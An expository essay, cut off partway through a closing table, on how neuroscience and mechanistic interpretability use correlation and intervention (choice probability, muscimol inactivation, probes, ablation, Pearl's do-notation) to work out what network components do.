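# Correlation, perturbation and their combination in finding what the parts of a brain or neural network do

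## Components, behaviours and the causal question

Brains and artificial neural networks both produce behaviour through many simple parts acting at once. Neuroscientists and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field that tries to explain how trained artificial networks compute their outputs, both try to find out what a given part contributes to a given behaviour. The part, or *component*, may be a neuron, a brain area, a unit or layer of an artificial network, or a pattern of activity across many units. The behaviour may be a bird's song, a monkey's choice between two targets, or the next word that a language model produces.

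Researchers can record a component's activity during a behaviour and look for a correlation between the two. They can also set the component's activity themselves, instead of letting the network determine it, and see whether the behaviour changes. This is called an *intervention* or, more often in neuroscience, a perturbation. It tests for causes, which recording alone cannot establish, but unlike recording it alters the network, which then differs somewhat from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

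### Three questions about one component

Suppose a neuron fires whenever a monkey reaches to the left. The recording shows that the neuron's activity accompanies the reach. Only an intervention can show whether changing that activity would change the reach, either because the reach depends on the neuron (necessity) or because the neuron can trigger the reach (sufficiency). A further question is whether the neuron helps produce the reach when no experimenter interferes. What a component contributes when the network runs normally is its *causal role*, which is distinct from both a correlation and the effect of an intervention.

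Papers in both fields often confuse these questions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find the same two mistakes in neuroscience and interpretability. Researchers find information in a component and conclude that the network uses it, or they find that intervening on a component has an effect and conclude that they know what the component computes.

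*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking the same units in a language model, one by correlation and one by intervention. The first sorts a unit's activity into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about a two-way label on the prompt. The second sets the unit to zero and measures how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. The rankings can disagree without either being wrong, because a unit can carry plenty of information about the label that nothing later in the model uses.

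Removing a part can also have an effect that differs from the part's causal role, and different causes can produce the same change in behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, repeat an old riddle: if removing a transistor from a radio adds noise to the sound, is it the transistor's function to improve the signal-to-noise ratio? It may be, but removing a part will disrupt the radio somehow, and the disruption need not resemble the job the part was doing. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* describes a hypothetical manipulation that makes rodents press a lever for cocaine less often. The manipulation might act on attention, on motivation or on how the drug works in the body, and the count of lever presses would look similar in each case.

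In the opposite case, a component produces a behaviour, but removing the component leaves the behaviour unchanged. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and their standard example is of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's would have. So whether the bottle breaks does not depend on Suzy's throw, even though her rock broke it. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that neural networks contain real cases of preemption.

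A component's causal role matters to anyone who claims to explain how a behaviour comes about, but not everyone needs to know it. If the manipulation that reduced lever pressing also reduced cocaine use in patients, a clinician would mostly want to know whether the benefit outweighed the side effects, as the guidelines acknowledge. Someone who only wants to prune a model without harming its performance is in a similar position.

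### From Broca to language models

The earliest evidence came from injury. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca reported on patients who had lost their speech and had damage in the left frontal lobe, and he inferred that speech depends on that region. Permanent destruction of tissue is called a *lesion*, and temporary silencing by a drug, cooling or light is called *inactivation*. Nineteenth-century researchers also stimulated living brains through electrodes to localise functions (Krug, Salzman and Waddell, 2015, *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*). In the twentieth century, once electrodes were fine enough to record single neurons, researchers turned towards correlation. They found cells that responded to an oriented bar or to a face, and some at first proposed that such cells explained how the brain represents objects. Researchers turned back to intervention with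 optogenetics, which dates from the 2000s. They give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then switch those neurons on or off with light. Research on artificial networks went through much the same sequence in about a decade. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the filters of an image classifier responded to, and between 2016 and 2019 many groups trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict some property of the input from a model's internal activity. Interventions followed. The main ones are *ablation*, which replaces a component's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input, and *activation patching*, which runs a model on one input while giving a component the value it had on another.

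### What the components are

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through synapses. Excitatory signals make it more likely to fire, and inhibitory signals make it less likely. When the balance passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse. Spikes look much alike, so researchers usually summarise a neuron's activity by its *firing rate*, the number of spikes per second. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a strongly inhibited neuron and a neuron with no input can look identical in a recording. A *brain area* is a region whose neurons have similar connections and response properties. Areas connect in loops, so a change in one area can affect others and, through them, the area where it began.

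A unit in an artificial network is simpler. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight that the network learned in training, and passes the sum through a fixed function; the resulting number is its *activation*. Most current language models arrange their units as a *transformer*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector begins the *residual stream*: one running vector for each token position, to which every layer adds something. If h is the residual stream on entering a layer, the layer computes

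h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. The attention term comes from several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head derives a query, a key and a value for every position. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the positions available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the stream. Heads therefore move information between positions. The *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) does not. As *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out, it applies the same small network to each position separately. After the last layer a final step converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

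Every layer adds to the stream, so the stream at the end equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. (Barez and colleagues leave out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input amounts to little more than rescaling.) But the components' outputs are not independent contributions, because a head in layer 10 takes its input from a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 9. Changing a head in layer 3 may therefore change the outputs of later heads and MLP layers. Any such change elsewhere in the network is a *secondary change*, and these also occur in brains.

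It is also not obvious which parts to count as components. Barez and colleagues describe single neurons in language models that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. For this reason, many researchers instead study *directions in activation space*, which are fixed patterns across many units that can be present more or less strongly. The same doubt arises for brains. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that individually respond to them. Hu and colleagues therefore advise treating the choice of component as a hypothesis. An experiment on a single neuron can give a null result simply because the neuron was the wrong unit to test.

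### Observing a value and setting it

Statisticians and computer scientists have a notation for the difference between recording and intervening, due largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A *structural causal model* is a list of variables with an equation for each one that says how its value follows from the others. Variables whose values come from outside the model have no equation. An artificial network fits this description without any forcing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

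H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Nothing inside is random. The only uncertainty is about which input arrives.

Let A be some component. P(Y | A = a) describes how the output Y is distributed in cases where A happens to have the value a. P(Y | do(A = a)) describes how it is distributed when somebody sets A to a. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* explains the difference with stained fingers. Stains help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, which makes smoking a *confounder*. Scrubbing the fingers clean does not change the risk, so P(cancer | stains) varies with the stains but P(cancer | do(stains)) does not.

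Formally, do(A = a) replaces the equation for A with the constant a. *Causality, mediation and time* gives Pearl's term for this operation, "surgery", which removes the arrows leading into A and leaves the other equations unchanged. The values downstream of A can still change, so even a perfect intervention can cause secondary changes.

Pearl's surgery sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the equations for the others unchanged. Researchers can do this exactly in an artificial network by overwriting one number. In a brain it is an idealisation, because experimenters can inhibit or excite tissue but can rarely fix a neuron's firing at a chosen value. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* warns that any manipulation reconfigures the brain and resets it to a new state, so some of the other equations may change as well.

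Jazayeri and Afraz argue that the causal claims an experiment supports depend on which variable the experimenter set at random. Recording can therefore support causal claims, and stimulation can leave some relationships merely correlational. For example, a marmoset might judge where a sound comes from while electrodes record its auditory neurons. If the experimenter randomises the position of the sound, the recording supports the claim that the position drives the neurons, but not that the neurons drive the judgement. Similarly, if light randomises the firing of the neurons that run from area A to area B in a mouse, the experiment can show that these neurons affect both area B and behaviour. The evidence that area B affects behaviour is still only correlational, because the light may have affected behaviour by some other route.

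Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to a language model that sometimes refuses requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. A counterfactual question would be what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied.

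Counterfactuals, the top rung of Pearl's hierarchy, are easier to test in artificial networks. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) stresses that nobody can treat the same patients again without the drug to see how they would have fared. A computer, however, can run the same model on the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues still regard claims about interventions that nobody has run as largely unverifiable. Even a verified counterfactual does not by itself establish a causal role. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that another rock would otherwise have broken, the bottle would not have survived without her throw, yet her throw still caused the break.

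Every equation in an artificial network is open to inspection, but a complete list of equations doesn't explain what each part does. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), intervening on single neurons in an ordinary layered network reveals a causal link from each neuron to all the neurons downstream, which merely reproduces the network's architecture. If nearly every neuron affects nearly every neuron after it, finding that one has an effect is not very informative. It is more informative to ask how large the effect is, on which inputs it appears and by what route it travels.

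### A network with a worker, a passenger and a backup

A very small network is enough to hold the three questions apart. Its input x is either 0 or 1, it has three components, and its output is Y:

- A = x
- B = x
- C = max(0, x − A)
- Y = A + C

A copies the input and passes it to the output. B copies the input equally well but does not appear in the equation for Y, so it is a *passenger*. C is a *silent backup* for A, roughly as Billy is for Suzy. It receives excitation from x and inhibition from A, which cancel as long as A follows x. The function max(0, ·) keeps C from going negative, much as a firing rate cannot drop below zero, and many artificial networks apply the same function to their units.

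A reader can see the three causal roles directly in the equations. An experimenter who could only record A, B, C and Y, or set some of them and observe the others, would have to infer the roles from the data.

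## Why activity that accompanies a behaviour may not cause it

Suppose an experimenter records the network of A, B and C over many trials, with x at 0 in half of them and 1 in the rest. When x is 0, all three components and Y are 0. When x is 1, A, B and Y are 1 and C stays at 0. A and B both predict Y perfectly, although only A contributes to it. C never varies, so it shows no correlation with Y, although switching it on would raise Y. More trials would not help, because every trial looks like one of these two. In Pearl's notation, P(Y = 1 | B = 1) is 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(B = 1)) is only one half, because Y still follows x when B is set to 1.

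To get from "A's activity predicts the behaviour" to "A's activity causes the behaviour", a researcher needs several further premises:

- the correlation is not an accident of the data;
- nothing else drives both A and the behaviour;
- the influence does not run backwards, from the decision or the movement to A;
- later components use the part of A's activity that predicts the behaviour.

The premise about common drivers is false for B because x drives both B and Y, and the premise about use is false because nothing uses B's output. But x also drives both A and Y, and A is a cause of Y. So a common input doesn't show that a component has no effect on Y, only that its correlation with Y can't establish whether it does.

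### Choice probability

Neuroscientists have debated these premises mostly through one measurement. Urai and Murphy (2016), in a commentary on *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, credit it to Britten and colleagues, who recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area whose neurons respond to motion, while macaques judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Single neurons' firing rates predicted the monkey's answer even when the same stimulus was repeated.

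The measurement is *choice probability*. *Interneuronal correlations at longer time scales predict decision signals* defines it as the probability that an independent observer, seeing only the neuron's spikes, correctly predicts the coming choice. To compute it, a researcher takes trials with the same stimulus and sorts them by what the animal chose. If r₊ is the spike count on a random trial where the animal chose the neuron's preferred direction, and r₋ the count on a random trial where it chose the other, then

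choice probability = P(r₊ > r₋) + ½ P(r₊ = r₋)

A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's activity predicts the choice no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly.

Holding the stimulus fixed removes it as a confounder and leaves noise. The original interpretation was that a random surge in a sensory neuron's activity influences the decision. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes three wiring patterns that would each give three neurons a measurable choice probability. In one, the neurons share an input that carries sensory signals. In another, they share a feedback signal from a more central site. In the third, only one neuron receives either kind of signal, and the other two show traces of it because they are connected to that neuron.

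A little arithmetic shows how much shared noise can do. Let a decision depend on the summed activity of N neurons whose noise has equal variance and a correlation c between any two. Each neuron's correlation with the sum is then

√((1 + (N − 1)c) / N)

which is about 0.33 for 100 neurons and c = 0.1. Now add a neuron that has the same noise correlation with each of the hundred but no influence on the decision at all. Its correlation with the sum is

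c√N / √(1 + (N − 1)c)

or about 0.30. A recording would need a great many trials to tell the contributor from the bystander. If the noise were independent (c = 0), the two values would be 0.1 and 0, and choice probability would be a fair guide to who contributes. *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* accordingly warns that anyone who uses choice probability to work out how later areas read sensory neurons must make assumptions about shared noise, feedback and the readout itself.

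Timing should help reveal feedback, since a decision has to form before it can influence the sensory neurons, but in practice the timing has been hard to interpret. Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, built a model in which a sensory circuit and a decision circuit excite each other. The sensory contribution to choice probability fades during the trial while the feedback contribution grows, and the total stays roughly level. A level total therefore doesn't mean that a single process produces it. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes one monkey in which the time course in the second visual area (V2) fits an early feedforward contribution, while that in the primary visual cortex (V1) strongly suggests feedback.

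An animal's earlier choices influence its current one, so if the decision circuit feeds its state back to sensory neurons, past choices should affect choice probability. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* found no appreciable effect. Either the feedback is negligible, which contradicts other evidence, or past choices enter the decision at a stage that does not feed back to those neurons.

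Hou, Laamerad and colleagues tested this more directly in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026). They recorded the *local field potential*, a voltage around the electrode that reflects the combined activity of many cells, in two visual areas, MT and V4, of four macaques. Then they infused muscimol, a drug that stops local neurons from spiking. The field potential shrank but did not disappear, because it also reflects signals arriving from elsewhere. In the band from 30 to 70 Hz, choice probability was 0.526 before the drug and 0.521 after it, with no reliable difference. The silenced neurons could not send anything to the rest of the brain, so this choice-related signal was not influencing the choice through them.

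In the band from 70 to 150 Hz, choice probability fell from 0.521 to chance (0.501). Hou and colleagues take this as consistent with a causal contribution. This inference is weaker than the one about the lower band, because activity in the higher band closely follows local spiking. Silencing the spikes would have removed the band's choice signal whether those spikes were driving the decision or reflecting it. Performance got worse under the drug, so MT and V4 clearly matter for the tasks, but it is still uncertain which part of their choice-related activity matters.

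### Silencing the areas that predict the choice

If choice probability measured how much an area contributes to decisions, silencing the areas with the highest values should impair decisions the most. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested this in MT and in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of parietal cortex where many researchers had thought evidence for a decision accumulates.

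Two macaques watched a motion stimulus and reported its direction with a rapid eye movement, or saccade, to one of two targets. In LIP, firing rates rose or fell during the stimulus, more steeply when the motion was stronger, as expected if the neurons were adding up evidence. Mean choice probability was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. Katz and colleagues then infused muscimol at the sites where they had found the most neurons typical of each area, and used electrodes a millimetre away to confirm that neurons had stopped firing. They estimated that each infusion silenced a sphere of tissue about 2.5 mm in radius.

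| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Inactivation sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion direction | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The deficit after MT inactivation vanished when the experimenters moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so drowsiness or distraction cannot explain it. The drug did work in LIP. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often, and their saccades to that side landed less accurately. In the motion task, the monkeys showed no such bias after LIP inactivation, and they weighted early and late parts of the stimulus as before.

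*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes a similar mismatch in macaques judging which direction they were moving in. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) correlated substantially more strongly with the animals' choices than neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), and the difference did not come from better sensitivity to the stimulus. Yet inactivating VIP did not significantly change performance, while inactivating MSTd substantially impaired it.

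Neurons with ramping activity like LIP's may accumulate evidence, or they may only read out an accumulation performed elsewhere. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* (2026) points out that correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may come from feedback or may have emerged with long training.

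They also concede that other areas might have taken over when LIP was silenced. They looked for signs of this within and across sessions and found none. In six further sessions they placed both targets on the side served by the silenced LIP, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and performance did not drop. But Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found such signs in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced a volume about 1.5 times as large in four monkeys, after mapping how far the relevant neurons extended, and examined the first hundred trials separately. At first all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced LIP less often. In most sessions this bias shrank over a few hundred trials, although the neurons stayed silent.

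So the null result in LIP is poor evidence that LIP has no causal role in such decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier infusions missed many of the relevant neurons, and that the conspicuous motion display in the Katz study gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time. The large effect in MT may also have another explanation, which is that inactivating MT disrupted a different area that the task depends on. The comparison between the areas still holds. Ranking MT and LIP by choice probability would have wrongly predicted which area's inactivation impaired performance more.

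### Movement signals across the mouse brain

Researchers used to record from areas they already suspected, which made it hard to know how unusual a correlation was. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration among many neuroscience groups, has since recorded almost everywhere in the mouse brain during one task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice and 279 brain areas.

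Activity correlated with the task in nearly every brain area. A decoder, a statistical model that predicts a variable from neural activity, could recover the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas in the main analysis. It could also use activity in nearly all 201 areas to predict whether the mouse had just received a reward. Much of the reward signal probably comes from licking, since the activity oscillated about ten times a second in step with the tongue.

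The study also shows how much a correlation depends on the controls. Mice answered correctly on about 81% of trials, so the image's position usually predicted their choice. A decoder could therefore predict the choice from an area that represents only the image. When Meshulam and colleagues compared trials that differed in one variable and matched on the others, the activity of about 4% of neurons in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved predicted the choice, and 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the image.

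The researchers also checked for accidental correlation by testing whether decoders could predict wheel movements from a different session, often with a different mouse, which the recorded neurons could not have produced or responded to. The decoders still had some success with speed, because wheel speed follows much the same course on every trial. The researchers subtracted this baseline before counting an area as informative, so that they would not mistake a shared time course for a relationship between the neurons and the wheel.

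Meshulam and colleagues say that their data cannot determine whether the different brain systems make specific contributions to the decision, but that the data do rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems subserves the behaviour. If "subserves" means "helps to cause", the data do not rule out that model, because a decision made in a few areas and then broadcast could produce the same map.

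*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) had already compared recordings with inactivation in a related task. Mice turned a wheel towards the stronger of two images, or held it still if no image appeared. The researchers imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex, recorded single neurons, and then silenced 52 sites one at a time by shining a laser on inhibitory neurons.

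Activity before a movement spread over the whole imaged surface, and neurons that predicted whether the mouse would move were most common in the primary motor cortex (15% of those recorded) and the primary somatosensory cortex (20%). Silencing those areas did not change how often the mouse moved. Its only effect on the movement was that silencing the primary motor cortex reduced the wheel's peak speed by about a fifth. Silencing biased the choice between left and right only in the visual cortex and a frontal area called the secondary motor cortex, where it made mice behave as if the image on the side opposite the silenced area were missing.

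In this task, stimulus signals predicted the effects of silencing well, even though movement signals predicted them poorly. The more accurately a site's activity revealed the presence of an image, the more silencing that site biased the choice. A brief laser pulse to the visual cortex impaired performance until about 130 milliseconds after the image appeared, and a pulse to the frontal area did so until about 174 milliseconds. Both times were close to when the area carried the most information about the image.

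Zatka-Haas and colleagues offer several explanations for the movement signals. The signals may control fine details of paw movement that the cameras missed, or produce fidgeting and changes of posture that the task does not require. Or they may be *corollary discharge*, a copy of a motor command that one circuit sends to others. The experiment could not rule out that other areas compensated when a single site was silenced, or that the movement signal is spread so widely that silencing one site barely reduces it. It also did not silence deeper brain structures, although some of the strongest choice signals in the brain-wide map were in the midbrain and hindbrain.

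### Selective units and probes in artificial networks

An artificial network makes it easier to check whether anything uses the information in a unit, because a researcher can ablate every unit in turn. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They scored each unit's *class selectivity* with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

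(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's mean activity for the class of image that excites it most, and μ₂ is its mean activity for all the other classes. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to everything scores 0. A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much ablating it reduced the network's overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can miss some effects, since a unit could matter a good deal for one class out of a thousand and barely change the average. Still, the result gives reason to doubt the common assumption that a network relies on its most selective units.

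A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If it does almost as well on the random labels as on a real property such as part of speech, its success on the real property is weak evidence about the network.

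A probe that passes this check still shows only that the information is present. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used *amnesic probing* to test whether a language model uses the information. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. Then they ran the model on from the edited activations and measured how much worse it predicted words. How well a conventional probe had found a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions worsened when that property was removed.

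Amnesic probing is an intervention and has the same problems as other interventions. For example, removing one property can damage another that tends to occur with it. However, amnesic probing tests whether the model uses a property, which an ordinary probe does not. Hu et al. and Joshi et al. still insisted on that distinction in 2026.

### Inferring connections from activity

One response to confounding is to record more components. If B is confounded because x drives it, then researchers who record x and everything else should be able to use a statistical model to infer which component influences which. Neuroscientists have long tried to recover wiring diagrams this way from recordings of many neurons.

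In networks with strong loops, the method runs into difficulty. Take a simple linear network in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the others' activity plus some noise. If x is the list of activities, W the table of connection weights and ξ the noise, then x = Wx + ξ. Solving for x gives

x = (I − W)⁻¹ξ = (I + W + W² + W³ + …)ξ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves ξ unchanged. W carries the effect of direct connections, W² that of routes with two steps, and so on. When the connections are weak, the later terms are tiny and the strongest correlations mostly mark direct connections. When they are strong, the long routes matter.

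In a large ring of neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours with weight w, a disturbance to one neuron also reaches the neuron two places away, even though the two are not directly connected. With w = 0.1, the disturbance there is about 10% as large as at the neighbour in between. With w = 0.45, it is about 63% as large, and a researcher could easily mistake the indirect influence for a direct connection.

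A model with exactly the right form can correct for this by attributing the distant correlation to the neurons in between. Das and Fiete showed in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020) that the correction fails when the model does not match the network's real dynamics. Even sophisticated methods, given unlimited data from every neuron, were biased towards inferring connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated. No model matches a real brain exactly, so recording more neurons for longer will not remove the error. Das and Fiete suggest that adding an intervention might reduce the bias, by recording while a simple suppressive input pushes the circuit far from its usual state.

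### What recordings can establish

Unlike interventions, recordings show the network as it normally runs. Jazayeri and Afraz picture each possible pattern of activity as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The patterns that occur during a task fill only a small part of that space, and finding that part requires recording. An experimenter who wants to set a neuron to a realistic value needs to know which values it takes and what other activity accompanies each one.

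Recordings also tell researchers where to intervene. Jeurissen and colleagues would not have known how much of LIP to silence without first mapping the neurons that stay active while a monkey plans a saccade. In the mouse experiment, recordings even predicted the results of inactivation. Zatka-Haas and colleagues fitted a model in which activity in the left and right visual cortex (V_L and V_R) and the left and right frontal area (M_L and M_R) adds up to the evidence for a leftward choice:

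Z_L = α_L + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L

Each v and m is a weight, α_L is a constant, and a matching equation gives the evidence for a rightward choice. The ratio of leftward choices to no movement is exp(Z_L). The researchers fitted the weights to recordings alone and then set one area's activity to zero in the model. The weight v_i was negative, so activity on one side of the visual cortex reduced the evidence for choosing the image on that same side. Both frontal weights were positive. The model therefore predicted that silencing the visual cortex would make mice turn the wheel the wrong way more often, while silencing the frontal area would not. A further inactivation experiment gave results close to both predictions. However, this success depended partly on earlier interventions, because the researchers had used the inactivation map to choose which two areas to put in the model.

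Recording a neuron while randomising the stimulus, as in the marmoset example, can show that the stimulus drives the neuron, but it reveals little about what the neuron does if much processing lies between the two. Jazayeri and Afraz give the example of an experiment showing that a looming threat causes activity in motor neurons, even though many steps of processing separate the threat from those neurons.

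Natural experiments, in which circumstances assign a treatment almost at random, can go further. Economists look for them because they often study questions on which nobody can run a trial. Marinescu, Lawlor and Kording recommended economists' methods to neuroscientists in *Quasi-experimental causality in neuroscience and behavioural research* (2018). One of these methods, *regression discontinuity*, uses a sharp threshold. If every student who scores 80 or more wins a scholarship, students who scored 79 and 80 are probably much alike, so a jump in later earnings at 80 is likely to be an effect of the scholarship.

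Neurons have thresholds too. If v is a neuron's total input, θ the level at which it fires, and Y some later behaviour, the effect of a spike is the jump in Y at the threshold:

effect = (average Y for v just above θ) − (average Y for v just below θ)

Trials in which the neuron's input falls just below or just above its threshold θ should have nearly the same stimulus and animal state, but differ in whether the neuron fired. Comparing them requires a great many trials near θ and a measurement of the neuron's input, which most recordings do not provide. The comparison gives the effect of a spike only when the input is near θ. It also fails if other neurons share that input and cross their own thresholds at the same point, because the jump at θ would then include their effects.

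A natural experiment also needs the component to vary while its usual causes stay nearly constant. That never happens in the network of A, B and C, because A and B both equal x on every trial. The only way to tell them apart is to set one of them by hand.

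## What removing or stimulating a component shows

An experimenter would find out that B is a passenger by setting it to 0 or to 1 and seeing that Y does not change. In a *loss-of-function* experiment, researchers remove or silence a component, and in a *gain-of-function* experiment, they increase its activity. Geneticists have summarised the results with the words "necessary" and "sufficient" for about seventy years, and neuroscientists have adopted these terms. Anderson and Sternberg (2019) define both words by the experiments in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*. A gene or a group of neurons is *necessary* for a process if removing it prevents the process. It is *sufficient* if increasing its activity makes the process happen more than usual, or at a time or place where it normally does not.

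### What each result licenses

A test of necessity needs occasions on which the behaviour would otherwise occur, and a test of sufficiency needs occasions on which it would not. Pearl built this difference into two probabilities, which an ecology paper, *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, sets out for a cause and an outcome that are each either 0 or 1. For a component A and a behaviour Y they are

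probability of necessity = P(Y would be 0 if A were 0, given that A = 1 and Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency = P(Y would be 1 if A were 1, given that A = 0 and Y = 0)

In the network of A, B and C, component A scores 0 for necessity because silencing it when x is 1 releases C, which keeps Y at 1. It scores 1 for sufficiency because switching it on when x is 0 raises Y to 1.

| Component | Set to 0 while x = 1 | Set to 1 while x = 0 |
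|---|---|---|
| A (worker) | Y stays at 1 | Y rises to 1 |
| B (passenger) | Y stays at 1 | Y stays at 0 |
| C (silent backup) | Y stays at 1 | Y rises to 1 |

A and C get identical results, although A always produces Y when the system runs normally and C never does. The dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, may be a real example of a component that is sufficient but not necessary. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, several studies concluded that animals can retrieve memories without it, and anyone who relied on those studies might never have discovered that activating it is enough to trigger retrieval.

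A gain-of-function effect shows that a component's activity can produce the behaviour in the state the researcher tested, but not that the behaviour ordinarily starts that way. A failed attempt to produce the behaviour shows less, because the researcher may have imposed the wrong pattern of activity or excited too few neurons.

If removing or disabling a component changes a behaviour, the behaviour depended, under the test conditions, on that component or on something else the intervention disturbed. According to Anderson and Sternberg, the absence of an effect shows only that the component is not essential, since other components may duplicate its work or take it over. The result also depends on which behaviour is tested. In a 2023 experiment described in the online course Neuro4ML, Lopes and colleagues destroyed the motor cortex of half their rats and then trained all of them to cross a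 row of steps. The two groups crossed equally well, even after the researchers made more and more of the steps unstable. They differed only when they first met an unstable step. Some intact rats investigated it and others adjusted their movements, but the rats without a motor cortex stopped moving for several seconds.

Losing a component can also abolish a behaviour just because other parts need that component in order to work. Anderson and Sternberg compare a car's petrol with its accelerator pedal. The car won't run without either, so a loss-of-function test can't distinguish them. Pressing the pedal harder makes the car go faster, but filling a half-full tank doesn't. Petrol is *permissive* because it only lets other parts work, while the pedal is *instructive* because its position determines what the car does. In a brain, an instructive component supplies information that the behaviour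 uses, and a permissive one supplies only background activity that other parts need.

A population of neurons can pass both tests even if no single neuron in it would, because some neurons may account for the effect of silencing the population and others for the effect of exciting it. Anderson and Sternberg would describe such neurons as necessary and sufficient "as a population".

### Double dissociation

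Damage to one area might impair a task simply because the task is hard and the animal is unwell. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *dissociation*, in which a lesion impairs one function and spares another. But the impaired task may just be more fragile. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe a stronger pattern, the *double dissociation*, in which a lesion in one area impairs function 1 but not function 2, and a lesion in another area impairs function 2 but not function 1. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain both results.

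Sharma, Panlilio and colleagues (2026), in *Functional interrogation of neuronal connections by chemoptogenetic presynaptic ablation*, found a double dissociation in zebrafish larvae. They gave a set of neurons a protein that becomes toxic when bound to a dye and exposed to near-infrared light, then aimed the light at one cluster or another in the hindbrain. Killing the cluster in the first segment reduced a slow kind of escape from sudden sounds, but did not reduce *prepulse inhibition*, the weakening of a startle response when a fainter sound comes just before the loud one. Killing the cluster in the fourth segment reduced prepulse inhibition but did not affect the slow escapes.

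The two clusters matter for different things, but a double dissociation doesn't show that either component is instructive. Draining the petrol from either of two cars stops only that car, yet petrol doesn't determine where a car goes.

### Instruments for changing a brain

The instruments differ in what they put in place of normal activity and in how long the change lasts.

| Intervention | What replaces normal activity | Duration |
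|---|---|---|
| Surgical lesion | Nothing; the tissue is gone, often with fibres that ran through it | Permanent |
| Toxin lesion (ibotenic acid) | Nothing; the neurons die but passing fibres survive | Permanent |
| Muscimol | Little or no spiking near the injection | Hours |
| Cooling | Reduced activity in all the cooled tissue | Hours |
| Chemogenetics | Lower or higher firing in the chosen neurons | Typically hours |
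| Optogenetic silencing | Little or no spiking in the chosen neurons | From milliseconds, while the light is on |
| Gene knock-out | Activity of neurons that lack one protein | Usually lifelong |
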